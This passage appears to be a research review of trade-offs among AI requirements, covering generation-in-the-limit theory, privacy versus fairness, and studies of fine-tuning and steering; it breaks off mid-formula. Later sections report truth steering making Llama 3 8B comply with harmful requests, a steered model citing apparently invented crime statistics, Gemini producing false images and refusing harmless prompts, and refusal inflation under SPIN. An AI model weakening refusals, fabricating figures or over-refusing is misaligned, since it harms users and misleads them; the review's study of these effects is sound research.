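But a generator can have good average coverage and still leave large gaps. Suppose we remove the numbers from 2^k to 2^k + k, for every k, from the positive integers. Only 66 of the first 2,047 numbers are missing, about 3%, and that share approaches zero as the range grows. But the gaps grow longer without limit. If nearby numbers represent related texts, a generator that outputs only the remaining numbers misses larger and larger topics. Similarly, a medical assistant might cover nearly all of medicine on average and still have nothing on some family of rare diseases.

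Kleinberg and Wei therefore required good coverage in every sufficiently long stretch of the language. They proved that for some countable collections of languages, every generator that is eventually valid must leave arbitrarily long stretches almost entirely uncovered.

In a follow-up, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) explain that the reason is uncertainty about the target. Suppose the candidates include K and a chain of ever smaller languages inside it. These divide K into layers, and a cautious generator can't safely use a layer until the adversary reveals a string from it. The adversary therefore takes the first string in every layer, and the two then alternate within that layer. In a stretch of 60 strings, the generator gets 30 if they form a single layer, 20 if they form 20 layers of three, and none if every string is its own layer.

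Each layer adds a loss of at most half a string, so the total loss from any fixed number of layers is negligible over long stretches. The gaps persist only when the number of layers can keep growing. For any value from 0 to 1/2, Kleinberg and Wei constructed a collection in which the best possible local coverage of some target equals that value.

When strings lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best possible coverage of every target. Kleinberg and Wei proved that in two or more dimensions, which is closer to how language models represent text, better coverage of one possible target can require worse coverage of another. Developers would then have to decide which targets matter most.

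Tolerating a few errors can ease the conflict. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, found that a generator often can't be both fully valid and broad if it must achieve that breadth in good time, but that allowing rare errors makes timely breadth possible. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every level of coverage and every rate of error, some collection allows that combination and nothing stricter. Occasional false statements may be acceptable in exchange for broader coverage in an assistant that writes practice cases for students, but much less so in one that recommends doses.

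## Can requirements that are compatible in pairs be impossible together?

The conflicts so far have mostly been between two requirements, but testing requirements in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose a third of the assistant's drafts break only the first of three rules, a third break only the second, and the rest break only the third. For any two rules, a third of the drafts satisfy both, but no draft satisfies all three. Each pair has a modest interaction of 0.29 nats, while the interaction of all three is infinite.

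Wang and Ye use the finite-intersection Helly number, which for languages is the number of rules a developer would have to test at once. It is the smallest h such that, whenever a family of languages has only finitely many strings in common, some h or fewer of those languages already have only finitely many in common. If h is 2, testing pairs is enough. But h can be infinite, as it is for the rules "larger than 1", "larger than 2", "larger than 3" and so on, because infinitely many integers satisfy any finite selection of these rules but none satisfies them all. Wang and Ye proved that if a private generator can succeed on a collection after n distinct examples, and the slack δ is below 1/n, then h is at most n.

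Prediction tools are a well-known example of this conflict. Suppose a clinic screens two groups of 1,000 patients, with 500 ill people in group 1 and 200 in group 2. It wants three shares to be equal across the groups: the share of ill patients the tool flags, the share of flags that are correct, and the share of healthy patients it flags. If the tool flags 80% of the ill patients in each group and 80% of its flags are correct, it flags 100 of the 500 healthy patients in group 1 (20%) but only 40 of the 800 in group 2 (5%). The clinic can equalise any two of these shares but not all three, unless the groups have the same rate of illness or the tool is perfect or catches no ill patients. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts the proofs. It also describes a study of 18 real datasets in which many models came close to meeting such criteria together once the researchers allowed small differences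 between groups.

### A refusal can reveal a secret

For generators, validity, harmlessness and privacy can also be compatible in pairs but impossible together. No published theorem seems to state this, but an example follows from combining the game with a harmful language that Anastasopoulos and colleagues defined with the barrier to private identification that Mehrotra and colleagues proved.

Let the strings be the integers. K is the set of all positive integers, and the generator knows this. H is either the even positive integers or all the positive integers. As before, the generator must abstain exactly when only finitely many strings meet its requirements. It can satisfy any two of the requirements:

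- **Validity and privacy.** At step t, it picks a random number from 1 to t³ and ignores the data. The chance of picking a number that the adversary has already revealed is at most 1/t². These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 this happens only finitely often.
- **Harmlessness and privacy.** It outputs −1, −2, −3 and so on, which are never harmful.
- **Validity and harmlessness.** It outputs new odd numbers until the adversary reveals an odd number as harmful, and then abstains forever.

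The last strategy isn't private, because a single record can switch the generator to abstaining for good.

Suppose that some private generator met all three requirements. An observer could watch its outputs and guess "all positive integers" whenever it abstained and "even numbers" whenever it didn't. From some step on, these guesses about H would always be right. They would also be as private as the generator, because they only post-process its outputs. The examples from K don't help, since K is known and anyone could produce them. But the even numbers lie inside the positive integers, and Mehrotra and colleagues' barrier rules out private identification for any such pair of languages, whatever ε is. Therefore, no private generator can meet all three requirements.

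A natural attempt fails when the adversary reveals harmful numbers slowly. The generator could count the odd numbers revealed as harmful, add noise to the count at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, and abstain if the result exceeds √t. With noise of scale proportional to j²/ε at the j-th check, the whole stream is private, and false alarms eventually stop. But if the adversary reveals the k-th harmful odd number at step k⁴, the count grows only like the fourth root of t, so the generator eventually stops abstaining and outputs harmful numbers forever.

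If the generator never has to abstain, the task is easy even with privacy, because the generator can ignore the data and output random odd numbers from an ever larger range. These numbers are safe whenever any output is safe. The conflict is therefore between privacy and determining when to abstain.

This problem seems realistic. If the clinic's assistant stops discussing a drug the day after a patient complains about it, anyone who notices the change learns something about the complaint. The privacy guarantee has to cover refusals because they are outputs too. There would be no conflict if the evidence of harm were public, as published drug warnings are, and only the patients' notes needed protection.

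A clinic that only needs to be right most of the time faces a delay instead of an impossibility. Suppose m complaints separate the file that calls for refusal from the file that doesn't, and the assistant may decide wrongly with probability at most β in either case. It must then refuse with probability at least 1 − β for one file and at most β for the other, so group privacy requires 1 − β ≤ e^(mε) · β, or

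β ≥ 1/(1 + e^(mε)).

At ε = 1, this is 27% for one complaint and 0.7% for five. At ε = 0.1, the assistant can't be 99% reliable until there are 46 complaints, and patients could be harmed before then.

Random records remove the impossibility, because an adversary can no longer hold back the odd numbers. They still leave a cost. Li and colleagues proved an inequality that covers this case. If one record in 100 is a harmful odd number whenever H is everything, the two error probabilities add up to at least

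(1 − 0.01 · (1 − e^(−ε)))^n

after n records. Getting both below 1% takes at least 4,100 or so records at ε = 0.1, compared with about 390 without privacy.

### Matching proportions in private

Privacy also conflicts with representativeness, though this conflict is milder. Suppose a generator's probability of producing text about group A must stay within α of the group's share of the examples. If all n examples come from group A, the probability must be at least 1 − α. If none do, it must be at most α. The two datasets differ in n records, so the calculation for refusals applies again:

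α ≥ 1/(1 + e^(nε)).

At ε = 1, α must be at least 0.27 with one record but only 0.007 with five, so the conflict seems to vanish with only a few more records.

Less extreme datasets give a stronger bound. Compare a dataset that has no examples from group A with one that has k out of n. The probability must be at most α for the first and at least k/n − α for the second, so

α ≥ (k/n) / (1 + e^(kε)).

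With ε = 1, five records and k = 1, the minimum is 0.054, eight times the previous figure. The conflict still shrinks with more data, but roughly in proportion to 1/n rather than exponentially.

A simple method comes fairly close to this minimum for two groups. It adds c = 1/(e^ε − 1) imaginary examples to each group and uses the resulting shares as probabilities. Changing one real record can raise a group's probability by a factor of at most (c + 1)/c, which equals e^ε. For a single output, the table gives the smallest α the bound permits and the α this method guarantees.

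| Records | Bound, ε = 1 | Method, ε = 1 | Bound, ε = 0.1 | Method, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.378 | 0.396 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.080 |

With 100 records, the error is at most eight percentage points even under the stricter guarantee. But Peale and colleagues require representative outputs at every step, including the first, when there is only one example. Under that definition, α = 0.1 requires ε to be at least ln 9, about 2.2, no matter how much data arrives later. They mention an alternative that requires representation only in the limit, which avoids the problem.

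The figures above assume that outsiders see one generated text. If the clinic releases the whole model, they can see its probabilities. Under pure privacy, any model that could result from one dataset could result from every other dataset of the same size. A guarantee of representativeness would therefore require each possible model to represent both a dataset entirely from group A and one with nobody from group A. This is possible only if α ≥ 0.5, however many records there are. Allowing a small chance of an unrepresentative model removes this restriction, but for any α below 0.5 that chance must be at least 1/(1 + e^(nε)).

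### When the generator doesn't know which task it has

One more impossibility result sounds as if it were about combining requirements. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2025), in *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation*, proved that two collections of languages can each allow generation in the limit while their union does not. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, found the same result independently, with a construction that needs only the integers. A slightly simplified version uses these collections:

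- Each language in the first consists of finitely many integers and all the integers from some point upwards.
- Each language in the second consists of zero, all the negative integers and any set of positive integers.

A generator can output increasingly large positive numbers for the first collection and increasingly negative numbers for the second. It doesn't need examples to choose the direction in either case.

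If the target could come from either collection, the adversary begins by revealing 1, 2, 3 and so on. The target might be just the positive integers, so the generator must eventually output a positive number that the adversary hasn't revealed, such as 50. The adversary then permanently excludes 50 from the target, reveals 0, and continues with the other positive numbers. The examples still fit a language in the first collection, so the generator must eventually output another unrevealed positive number. The adversary excludes that one too and reveals −1.

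If this process stops, the target belongs to the first collection and the generator has failed to produce valid new numbers. If it goes on forever, the target contains every negative integer and belongs to the second collection, but the generator has made infinitely many errors. Randomness doesn't help, because the adversary can leave out a finite set that the generator is likely to choose from.

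Validity is the only requirement here, and every possible target has infinitely many valid strings. The generator fails because it can't determine which kind of target it faces. Taking the union of two collections enlarges the set of possible tasks; it doesn't add a constraint that shrinks the set of acceptable outputs. Hanneke and colleagues conclude that merging two working generators into a more powerful one isn't always possible. The failure also requires at least one of the collections to be uncountable, since the union of two countable collections is countable and therefore allows generation.

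But privacy can create this kind of uncertainty. Suppose every language in the first collection contains a marker string and no language in the second does. Without privacy, the generator can handle the union by outputting negative numbers until the marker appears and positive numbers afterwards. A purely private generator can't rely on the marker. It must have zero probability of making infinitely many errors on a genuine stream from the second collection. Replacing one record with the marker can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, so it stays at zero. The generator would therefore have to succeed whether or not the marker was genuine, which is the same impossible task as before.

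So validity and pure privacy can conflict even in the limit if the collection is uncountable. This doesn't contradict Mehrotra and colleagues' positive theorem, which covers countable collections and leaves uncountable ones to future work. Bai and colleagues' results also suggest such a conflict, since they found collections for which generation is possible but becomes impossible if the adversary inserts a single false example.

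### Privacy, harmlessness and representation at once

No published theorem appears to treat privacy, harmlessness and representation together. Li and Zhang's library covers 30 papers on this game and records 34 relationships between them, but their overview doesn't mention such a theorem. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites work on privacy, safe generation and representation, but as separate variants of the game. The closest proposal for language models is the conjecture in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) that a model can't be correct, unbiased and useful at once when a question doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. An example is "Which candidate should be selected?" with no criteria.

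The requirements can sometimes be met together. Suppose the generator knows K and H exactly, there are two groups with infinitely many safe strings each, and the adversary never repeats an example. The generator can make noisy estimates of the groups' shares at step numbers that grow by a few percent each time, choose a group according to the latest estimate, and output a random safe string from an ever larger part of that group. The outputs depend on the data only through the noisy estimates, so the whole stream can be private. Every output is valid and harmless, all but finitely many are new, and the proportions eventually stay within any chosen α. The problem is harder when the generator must also learn from private examples what is valid or harmful, and nobody has yet worked out which collections allow that.

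## Does fairness conflict with privacy or with factual accuracy?

In the generation game, fairness means matching the groups' shares, but most research on privacy and fairness is about classifiers, which sort people into classes such as urgent and non-urgent patients. For classifiers, fairness usually means equal error rates across groups. Under equal opportunity, for example, a triage tool must flag the same share of the urgent patients in every group. This research matters for chatbots too, because an assistant that sends some patients to hospital and others home is classifying them.

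### A private tool that must never be unfair

In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (2019), Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues argued that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates, even if the learner knows the whole population, not just a sample. According to *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021), the result is that no classifier with pure differential privacy and exact equal opportunity can be more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found an error in the 2019 proof but reached a stronger conclusion with a different argument.

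Suppose a triage tool uses only whether a patient has a certain blood marker, and the clinic's records include 20 urgent patients from group 2. If every urgent patient in both groups has the marker and nobody else does, flagging everyone with the marker is perfectly fair and perfectly accurate. If those 20 patients instead lack the marker, the same rule flags every urgent patient in group 1 and none in group 2. Flagging everyone without the marker does the reverse, so the only fair rules are to flag everyone or no one.

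A training method that guarantees fairness can therefore never produce either marker rule from the second version. The two versions differ in 20 records, so if the method also satisfies pure privacy, it can never produce the marker rule from the first version either, even though the rule would be fair and accurate there. The same reasoning applies to guaranteed representativeness.

Agarwal's proof extends this to every classifier. If a classifier gives different answers to two people from different groups, it is badly unfair on some possible population. A private method that guarantees fairness can therefore output only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same answer.

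Whether approximate fairness avoids this result depends on how the fairness requirement is relaxed. Letting the groups' error rates differ by ten percentage points doesn't help, because in the second version they differ by 100. Having the tool flag patients with some probability, as a generative model might, doesn't help much either. To keep the gap below ten points whatever the records contain, the tool must flag patients with and without the marker with probabilities within ten points of each other, which makes it nearly useless.

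It does help to accept a small chance of producing an unfair tool. At ε = 0.5, a method that finds the marker rule 90% of the time from the first version must also produce it from the second with a probability of at least 0.9 · e^(−10), or about 1 in 24,000. Few clinics would object to a risk that small. Cummings and colleagues allow for such a chance in their positive result, which shows that there is a private learner that is approximately fair with high probability.

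Allowing the slack δ is another way to avoid the conflict. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) used approximate privacy and built two algorithms that also aim to equalise error rates. They found trade-offs that appeared only when they required privacy, fairness and accuracy together. The trade-offs were milder if the classifier could use each person's group as an input. In the example, a tool given each patient's group could flag patients with the marker in group 1 and patients without it in group 2.

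Requiring exact fairness is part of the problem. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) shows that for certain populations, exact equal opportunity alone rules out any classifier more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer. But in the first version of the clinic's records, a fair and accurate rule exists, and only the privacy requirement makes it unattainable.

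### Small groups lose more

Approximate privacy removes the impossibility, but the shortage of data about small groups remains a problem. Suppose only five records, instead of 20, show whether urgent patients in group 2 have the marker. By the group-privacy bound, a tool with pure privacy at ε = 0.1 must choose the wrong rule at least 38% of the time for one of the two versions. The bound is negligible for a group with 500 such records, and a small δ barely changes these figures.

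Agarwal cites a 2019 study by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which private training reduced neural networks' accuracy most for underrepresented classes. Srivastava and colleagues later found that private fine-tuning made generative models' outputs more stereotyped, apparently because examples that contradicted the stereotypes lost influence. Other studies found that privacy could reduce or increase bias, depending on the data and the model.

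The best current evidence comes from *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026), which compares Google's VaultGemma, a model trained with differential privacy, with the ordinary Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. When the models scored pairs of ready-made sentences, VaultGemma gave the stereotyped sentence the higher score less often than the other two did. It was not reliably less biased when writing text, answering questions or predicting things like income from personal details. A model can evidently rate stereotypes as less likely without treating groups more equally in what it writes.

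Even the improvement in sentence scoring may partly reflect a weaker model, since a model that scored sentences at random would show no preference for stereotypes. One measure is meant to correct for this by multiplying neutrality by the share of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one. But a random model would still score about 67 out of 100, while a model that preferred meaningful sentences 90% of the time and stereotypes 65% of the time would score 63. VaultGemma was the least accurate of the three models in the tests described earlier, and the same differences in size and design make this comparison hard to interpret too.

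### Fairness between languages

Rust and Søgaard (2023), in *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, argue that privacy and fairness can support each other in a multilingual model. By fairness they mean that the model performs equally well in every language. If a model is trained on the same sentences in seven languages and represents all translations of a sentence identically, it is fair by construction. They claim that it is also private, because removing the French version of a sentence changes nothing when six translations remain.

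They concede that real models and datasets rarely come close to this. The proof also seems to have a gap, because identical representations are a property of a finished model, whereas differential privacy is defined by comparing training runs. A model could treat all translations alike and still have learned some fact from one French sentence. The protection would also be of little use to a patient. As Rust and Søgaard note, an attacker might still extract a social security number and just not know which language it leaked from.

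They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model with 277 million parameters, to label parts of speech and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained it on seven languages and tested it on seven others, both without privacy and with ε from 1 to 30. Accuracy fell as privacy became stricter, and on the second task no setting at ε = 1, the strictest level, did much better than guessing. The model's representations of translations were most similar without privacy, less similar at ε = 1, and least similar at the values of ε in between. But similar representations are only a proxy for fairness, and the main results average accuracy over languages, so they don't show whether private training widened the accuracy gaps between languages.

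Another of their theorems describes a firmer conflict. If the clinic's assistant gives a biased answer, an auditor may want to find out which training notes were responsible. Privacy limits how much any one note can affect the answer. At ε = 0.1, if an answer has a 50% probability, removing a single note can't lower that below about 45%, so no individual note can explain much of the bias. Privacy therefore makes this way of diagnosing unfairness less useful, though it doesn't make the assistant unfair.

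### Teaching a model to be discreet

These results concern what a model learns from individual records. Privacy awareness, by contrast, is the ability to recognise a request for personal information and respond properly, for instance by refusing to give out somebody's social security number. Neither kind of privacy guarantees the other. An assistant may refuse a direct question about a patient's diagnosis and still leak it in reply to a different prompt, and a privately trained assistant may answer the direct question with a guess.

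Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, make this distinction and study only awareness. They collected 1,000 privacy questions with safe answers and fine-tuned three open models on them. They then asked the models questions designed to elicit unfair content or breaches of privacy, and used an automated judge to decide whether each response was appropriate. In all three models, fairness awareness fell as privacy awareness rose.

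Each cell in the table shows the percentage of appropriate responses on fairness, then the percentage on privacy. The two middle columns show results from ordinary fine-tuning of all the model's weights.

| Model | Original | 1,000 privacy examples | The same number on each topic | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 66.8 / 74.1 | 36.5 / 82.7 | 54.2 / 79.0 | 75.0 / 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 / 66.4 | 52.9 / 78.1 | 55.7 / 77.9 | 63.4 / 71.5 |
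| Vicuna 7B | 55.0 / 37.6 | 45.1 / 49.0 | 40.5 / 53.0 | 57.8 / 44.1 |

Qian and colleagues suggest that some neurons serve both fairness and privacy awareness, so that training for one makes them serve the other less well. Their remedy, SPIN, needs no training. For each weight in the model, they estimate how much the model's fit to the fairness examples would change if that weight were zero, and do the same for the privacy examples. They then zero the weights that matter most for both, except any that also matter for general ability. In Mistral this affects only about 30 of the roughly 59 million weights in each module.

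SPIN improved both scores in every model. Qwen2's fairness score rose by 8.1 points (12.2% in relative terms) and its privacy score by 10.4 points (14.0%). Average scores on six tests of general ability changed by less than one point. Deleting randomly chosen weights didn't produce the same improvement.

The shared-neuron explanation is less convincing than the measurements. If privacy training harmed fairness only by pulling shared neurons in one direction, adding an equal number of fairness examples should have repaired most of the damage. But fairness stayed below its original level in all three models, and in Vicuna it fell further. In a fourth model, Llama 2 7B, training on both sets lowered both scores. Training on the privacy examples alone also cut Qwen2's rate of appropriate responses to toxic requests from 67.2% to 45.0%. These results would also fit a simpler explanation, that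 a small amount of fine-tuning on any topic weakens the caution a model learned earlier. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples would help distinguish the two explanations.

Zeroing weights supposedly important for fairness and privacy improved both, which is also odd. Both scores may have risen because the model refuses more often. With SPIN, Qwen2 used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often. A refusal usually counts as appropriate on these questions, and neither score measures how often a model refuses harmless ones. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a model that understands the issue from one that is only oversensitive to it.

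### When diversity produces falsehoods

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that it drew black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to. Google stopped it from generating images of people, and the next day a senior vice president published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024).

According to Raghavan, Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as showing people of only one ethnicity when a user asked for, say, football players. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so the push for diversity caused false pictures. Separately, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

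Whether diversity and accuracy conflict here depends on whether the diversity requirement applies to each disease or to the whole set of cases. Suppose the clinic asks for 100 practice cases, ten of them about prostate cancer, and wants half the patients to be women. If the requirement applies to each disease separately, five of the prostate cases must be wrong. If it applies to the whole set, the assistant can make all ten prostate patients men and 50 of the other 90 patients women, and no case has to be false. Google's account is consistent with the first kind of mistake, applying an aim that is sensible for pictures in general to prompts where the facts already determined the answer.

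### Tests that reward ignoring differences

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to a habit of treating any distinction between groups as unfair. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that it reviews, 32 rest on this idea, and a model could score perfectly on those by ignoring group differences.

They therefore built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and alike in the other half. Four of the benchmarks are about facts, including the law. For example, an American shop that bans headgear may turn away an applicant for wearing a baseball cap but has to accommodate a hijab. The other four are about values, such as whether a stereotype is more harmful when aimed at one group than another. People can reasonably dispute those answers, and Wang and colleagues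 advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they share.

They used two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model gets right. Contextual awareness measures how often a model is right to draw a distinction. It is the number of correct answers in the first half, divided by that number plus the number of times the model draws a distinction in the second half. A model that always distinguished between the groups, and always picked the right one when there was one, would score 100% on difference awareness but 50% on contextual awareness.

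Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, all of which are now old. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 95% on existing fairness benchmarks but seldom above 75% on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts telling a model to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, and sometimes made a model retract a correct statement, such as that women were overrepresented in an occupation, and say instead that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences made them draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

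The failure may come more from how models approach such questions than from what they know. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspected that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They asked each model whether the situation justified treating the groups differently before asking for its answer. They tested ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna, on four benchmarks, and this two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations. However, correcting a model's first judgement did not always improve its final answer. The researchers also used only the benchmarks about values, so their results don't show whether the method would prevent factual errors like Gemini's.

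### A proved trade-off, and what it assumes

*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proved a trade-off between factual accuracy and one measure of fairness. The measure ranges from 0, when a model always answers a question with the same group, to 1, when its answers are spread evenly over the groups. A model that is always right scores 0, and one that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.47 with two groups or 0.31 with four.

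This is true almost by definition, because a question with one right answer leaves no room for variety. Fairness doesn't require an even spread of answers to "Which group has the lowest life expectancy?" Huang and colleagues agree, so they test accuracy and fairness on different questions. For accuracy, they took 19 statistics about the United States, such as rates of poverty, crime and diabetes, and asked which sex or race had the highest or lowest figure. For fairness, they described everyday situations in which a model had to choose between individuals. In one, a supermarket guard must decide which of four people is least likely to have been shoplifting. They want these choices to show no pattern by group.

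Six language models named the right group 62% to 75% of the time, where guessing would average 37.5%, and scored 97 to 98 out of 100 for fairness. GPT-4o was the most accurate, yet its fairness score was within about one point of the best. Four image generators did worse on both counts. Three were no more accurate than guessing, and one of those, FLUX, also had the lowest fairness score, 61. Giving up accuracy evidently doesn't buy fairness. (The image results for race are rough, because the software that classified the faces got race wrong about 20% of the time in a check.)

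The fairness score combines evenness with a measure of whether the answers change between "highest" and "lowest", and a perfect mark on either is enough for a perfect score. A model that answered "male" to everything would therefore count as perfectly fair. Huang and colleagues accept this because such a model links neither sex to good or bad outcomes in particular, but a clinic would probably consider an assistant that wrote only about men unfair.

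One part of the experiment shows a tension between facts and fairness that is harder to remove by redefining the terms, because GPT-4o applied a true statistic about a group to individuals. When the prompt stated which race had the highest rate, the model picked a person of that race about 50% of the time in the matching situation, compared with 25% by chance.

### Which conflicts depend on the definition of fairness?

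A true statement about groups need not be unfair if the definition of fairness allows for relevant differences. The Gemini failure and the retracted facts therefore come from choosing a poor definition or enforcing it poorly. Predictions about individuals are a harder case.

Suppose 70% of patients in group 1 and 20% of those in group 2 have a disease, the groups are the same size, and the assistant has no information about a patient except the group. Its most accurate policy is to diagnose everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2, which is right 75% of the time. If fairness means ignoring the group, its most accurate policy is to diagnose nobody, which is right 55% of the time. Equal opportunity, which requires diagnosing the same share of ill patients in each group, lowers accuracy by the same amount, because with no other information the assistant can meet it only by diagnosing both groups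 at the same rate. A definition that requires only that stated risks be correct for each group doesn't reduce accuracy, since the assistant can tell patients in group 1 that their risk is 70% and those in group 2 that it is 20%.

The 20-point loss shrinks as the assistant learns more about each patient, and a perfect test would remove it under all three definitions. But Agarwal's result holds even with complete knowledge of the population, and it applies to any definition that forbids treating one group much worse than another. The clinic can avoid this result only by relaxing the privacy requirement, accepting a small risk of an unfair tool, or ruling out some kinds of population in advance.

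## Does changing a model to meet one requirement weaken another?

Two requirements that are compatible in principle can still be hard to build into the same model, because training for one may damage the other. For example, Qian and colleagues' models became worse at handling questions about fairness after being trained to protect personal information. In most experiments on this problem, researchers change a model for one purpose and then test it for others.

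### Preference training in 2024

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) is an early test of ordinary preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The study used four models that are now very old, three from the Pythia family and Llama-7B. Its data were about 100,000 pairs of responses, each with one preferred and one rejected, from a dataset that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants.

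They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred responses. They then applied preference training to the fine-tuned models, using either PPO, which rewards responses that a second model scores highly, or DPO, which learns directly from the pairs. They tested the models before training and after each stage. The table shows relative changes, averaged over the models and both methods.

| What the score counts | Change | Stage mostly responsible |
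|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations of provocative sentences | Negligible | The two stages cancelled out |
| Agreement with stereotypes | +150% | Imitation |
| Wrong acts the model fails to call wrong | −31% | Both |
| Correct answers about common misconceptions | −25% | Imitation |
| Private details revealed | +12% | Preference training |

Toxicity rose slightly when the models imitated the preferred responses because about 5.7% of those responses were highly toxic. The share was higher among the rejected responses, at 8.6%, so learning from the comparison between preferred and rejected responses reversed the increase.

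The stereotype and ethics results look contradictory, but both may come from a greater tendency to say "yes", which would make a model seem both more prejudiced and more ethical. The stereotype test asked whether the model agreed with a biased statement, so "yes" counted against it. The ethics test described 983 acts, all of them wrong, and asked whether each was wrong, so "yes" was always the right answer. Li and colleagues suspect that the training made models agree with users too readily, but they don't apply this explanation to the ethics scores.

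The privacy test presented the model with details such as phone numbers, an instruction to keep them private, and then a request for one of them. It therefore measured whether the model withheld information given in the conversation, not whether it leaked training data.

Nobody had chosen the training data with truthfulness or privacy in mind. The experiment is good evidence that training on general human preferences doesn't automatically produce these properties, but it provides little evidence about whether they conflict.

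### More truthful, less likely to refuse

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with more harmful requests after they steered it towards truthful answers. This happened with two published methods, ITI and TruthX. ITI strengthens the parts of a model that seem to promote truthful answers, and TruthX pushes the model's activations in a direction that a separate network has learned to associate with truth.

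They then built a simpler version by training a tiny add-on to make the model give wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The add-on could push activations along only one line, the "hallucination direction". Pushing them the opposite way should make the model more truthful.

The table shows the results for increasingly strong changes to the model. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests that drew a response an automated judge rated unsafe. AdvBench and StrongReject are collections of such requests.

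| Strength towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Up to strength 2, the change makes the model only slightly more truthful and slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests. Above that, refusals drop sharply. At strength 5, the model complied with three-quarters of the AdvBench requests and still got 74% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong.

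It isn't clear that truthfulness itself weakened refusal, because strong steering in any direction might disrupt it. Steering equally hard in random directions would have helped test this. Some sample responses to harmful requests have garbled openings such as "I'm't excited to", which suggests at least some disruption. But the model hadn't simply broken down, since its TruthfulQA score kept rising.

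Steering a model along directions unrelated to truth can also weaken refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering Qwen2.5 7B towards shorter answers raised its average attack success. Brevity shouldn't conflict with harmlessness, since a refusal can be very short.

Steering might also have made the model more willing to answer any question, whether or not its answer is true. Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with a question about race and crime that the ordinary model declines and a "truth-seeking" one answers. The answer gives crime rates for six groups and attributes them to the FBI, but the figures look invented, since all six end in 44.6 or 44.9.

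### Do truth and refusal share parts of the model?

Mahmoud and colleagues' own explanation is that some attention heads serve both behaviours. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. To find out what a head does, the researchers switched it off and measured how far the log-probability of a wrong answer and of a right answer fell. The head's score is

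(fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer).

If switching off a head lowers the wrong answer by 0.5 and the right one by 0.1, its score is +0.4, so the head was supporting the wrong answer. The same test, repeated with pairs of refusals and harmful responses, was used to find the heads that support refusal.

Some attention heads supported both wrong answers and refusals, and steering towards truth reduced their influence. Disabling the 20 most important shared heads in the original model raised attack success.

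This shows that the shared heads matter for refusal, but not that steering weakened refusal through them. A more direct test would be to steer the model towards truth while holding those 20 heads at their normal activity, and check whether it still refused. The overlap would also be more convincing if it were compared with the amount expected by chance. The refusal pairs came from 157 requests on which steering had already overcome the model's refusal, so they may overstate how closely the two behaviours are linked.

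Some independent evidence suggests that models share a mechanism for refusing when they lack the knowledge to answer and refusing when an answer would be harmful. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the two kinds of refusal have a common direction as well as directions of their own. Steering along the direction for either kind generally made models refuse more, and in a Llama model it did so on both kinds of prompt. The separate directions changed the reason the model gave. So a change that stops a model from saying "I don't know" could plausibly also stop it from saying "I can't help with that".

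### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

A head can take part in several behaviours, so freezing whole heads would also block useful learning. To separate the behaviours, Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent an activation with a few features from a long list and then reconstruct the activation from them. Because it can use only a few features at a time (about 80 here), each one often corresponds to something fairly specific.

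They looked for features that mattered when the model refused about 200 harmful requests, and discarded any that also mattered for wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. The refusal subspace, S, consists of every direction that combinations of the remaining features can produce.

Fine-tuning normally moves the model a small step in some direction g. The researchers replaced g with

g⊥ = g − Π(g),

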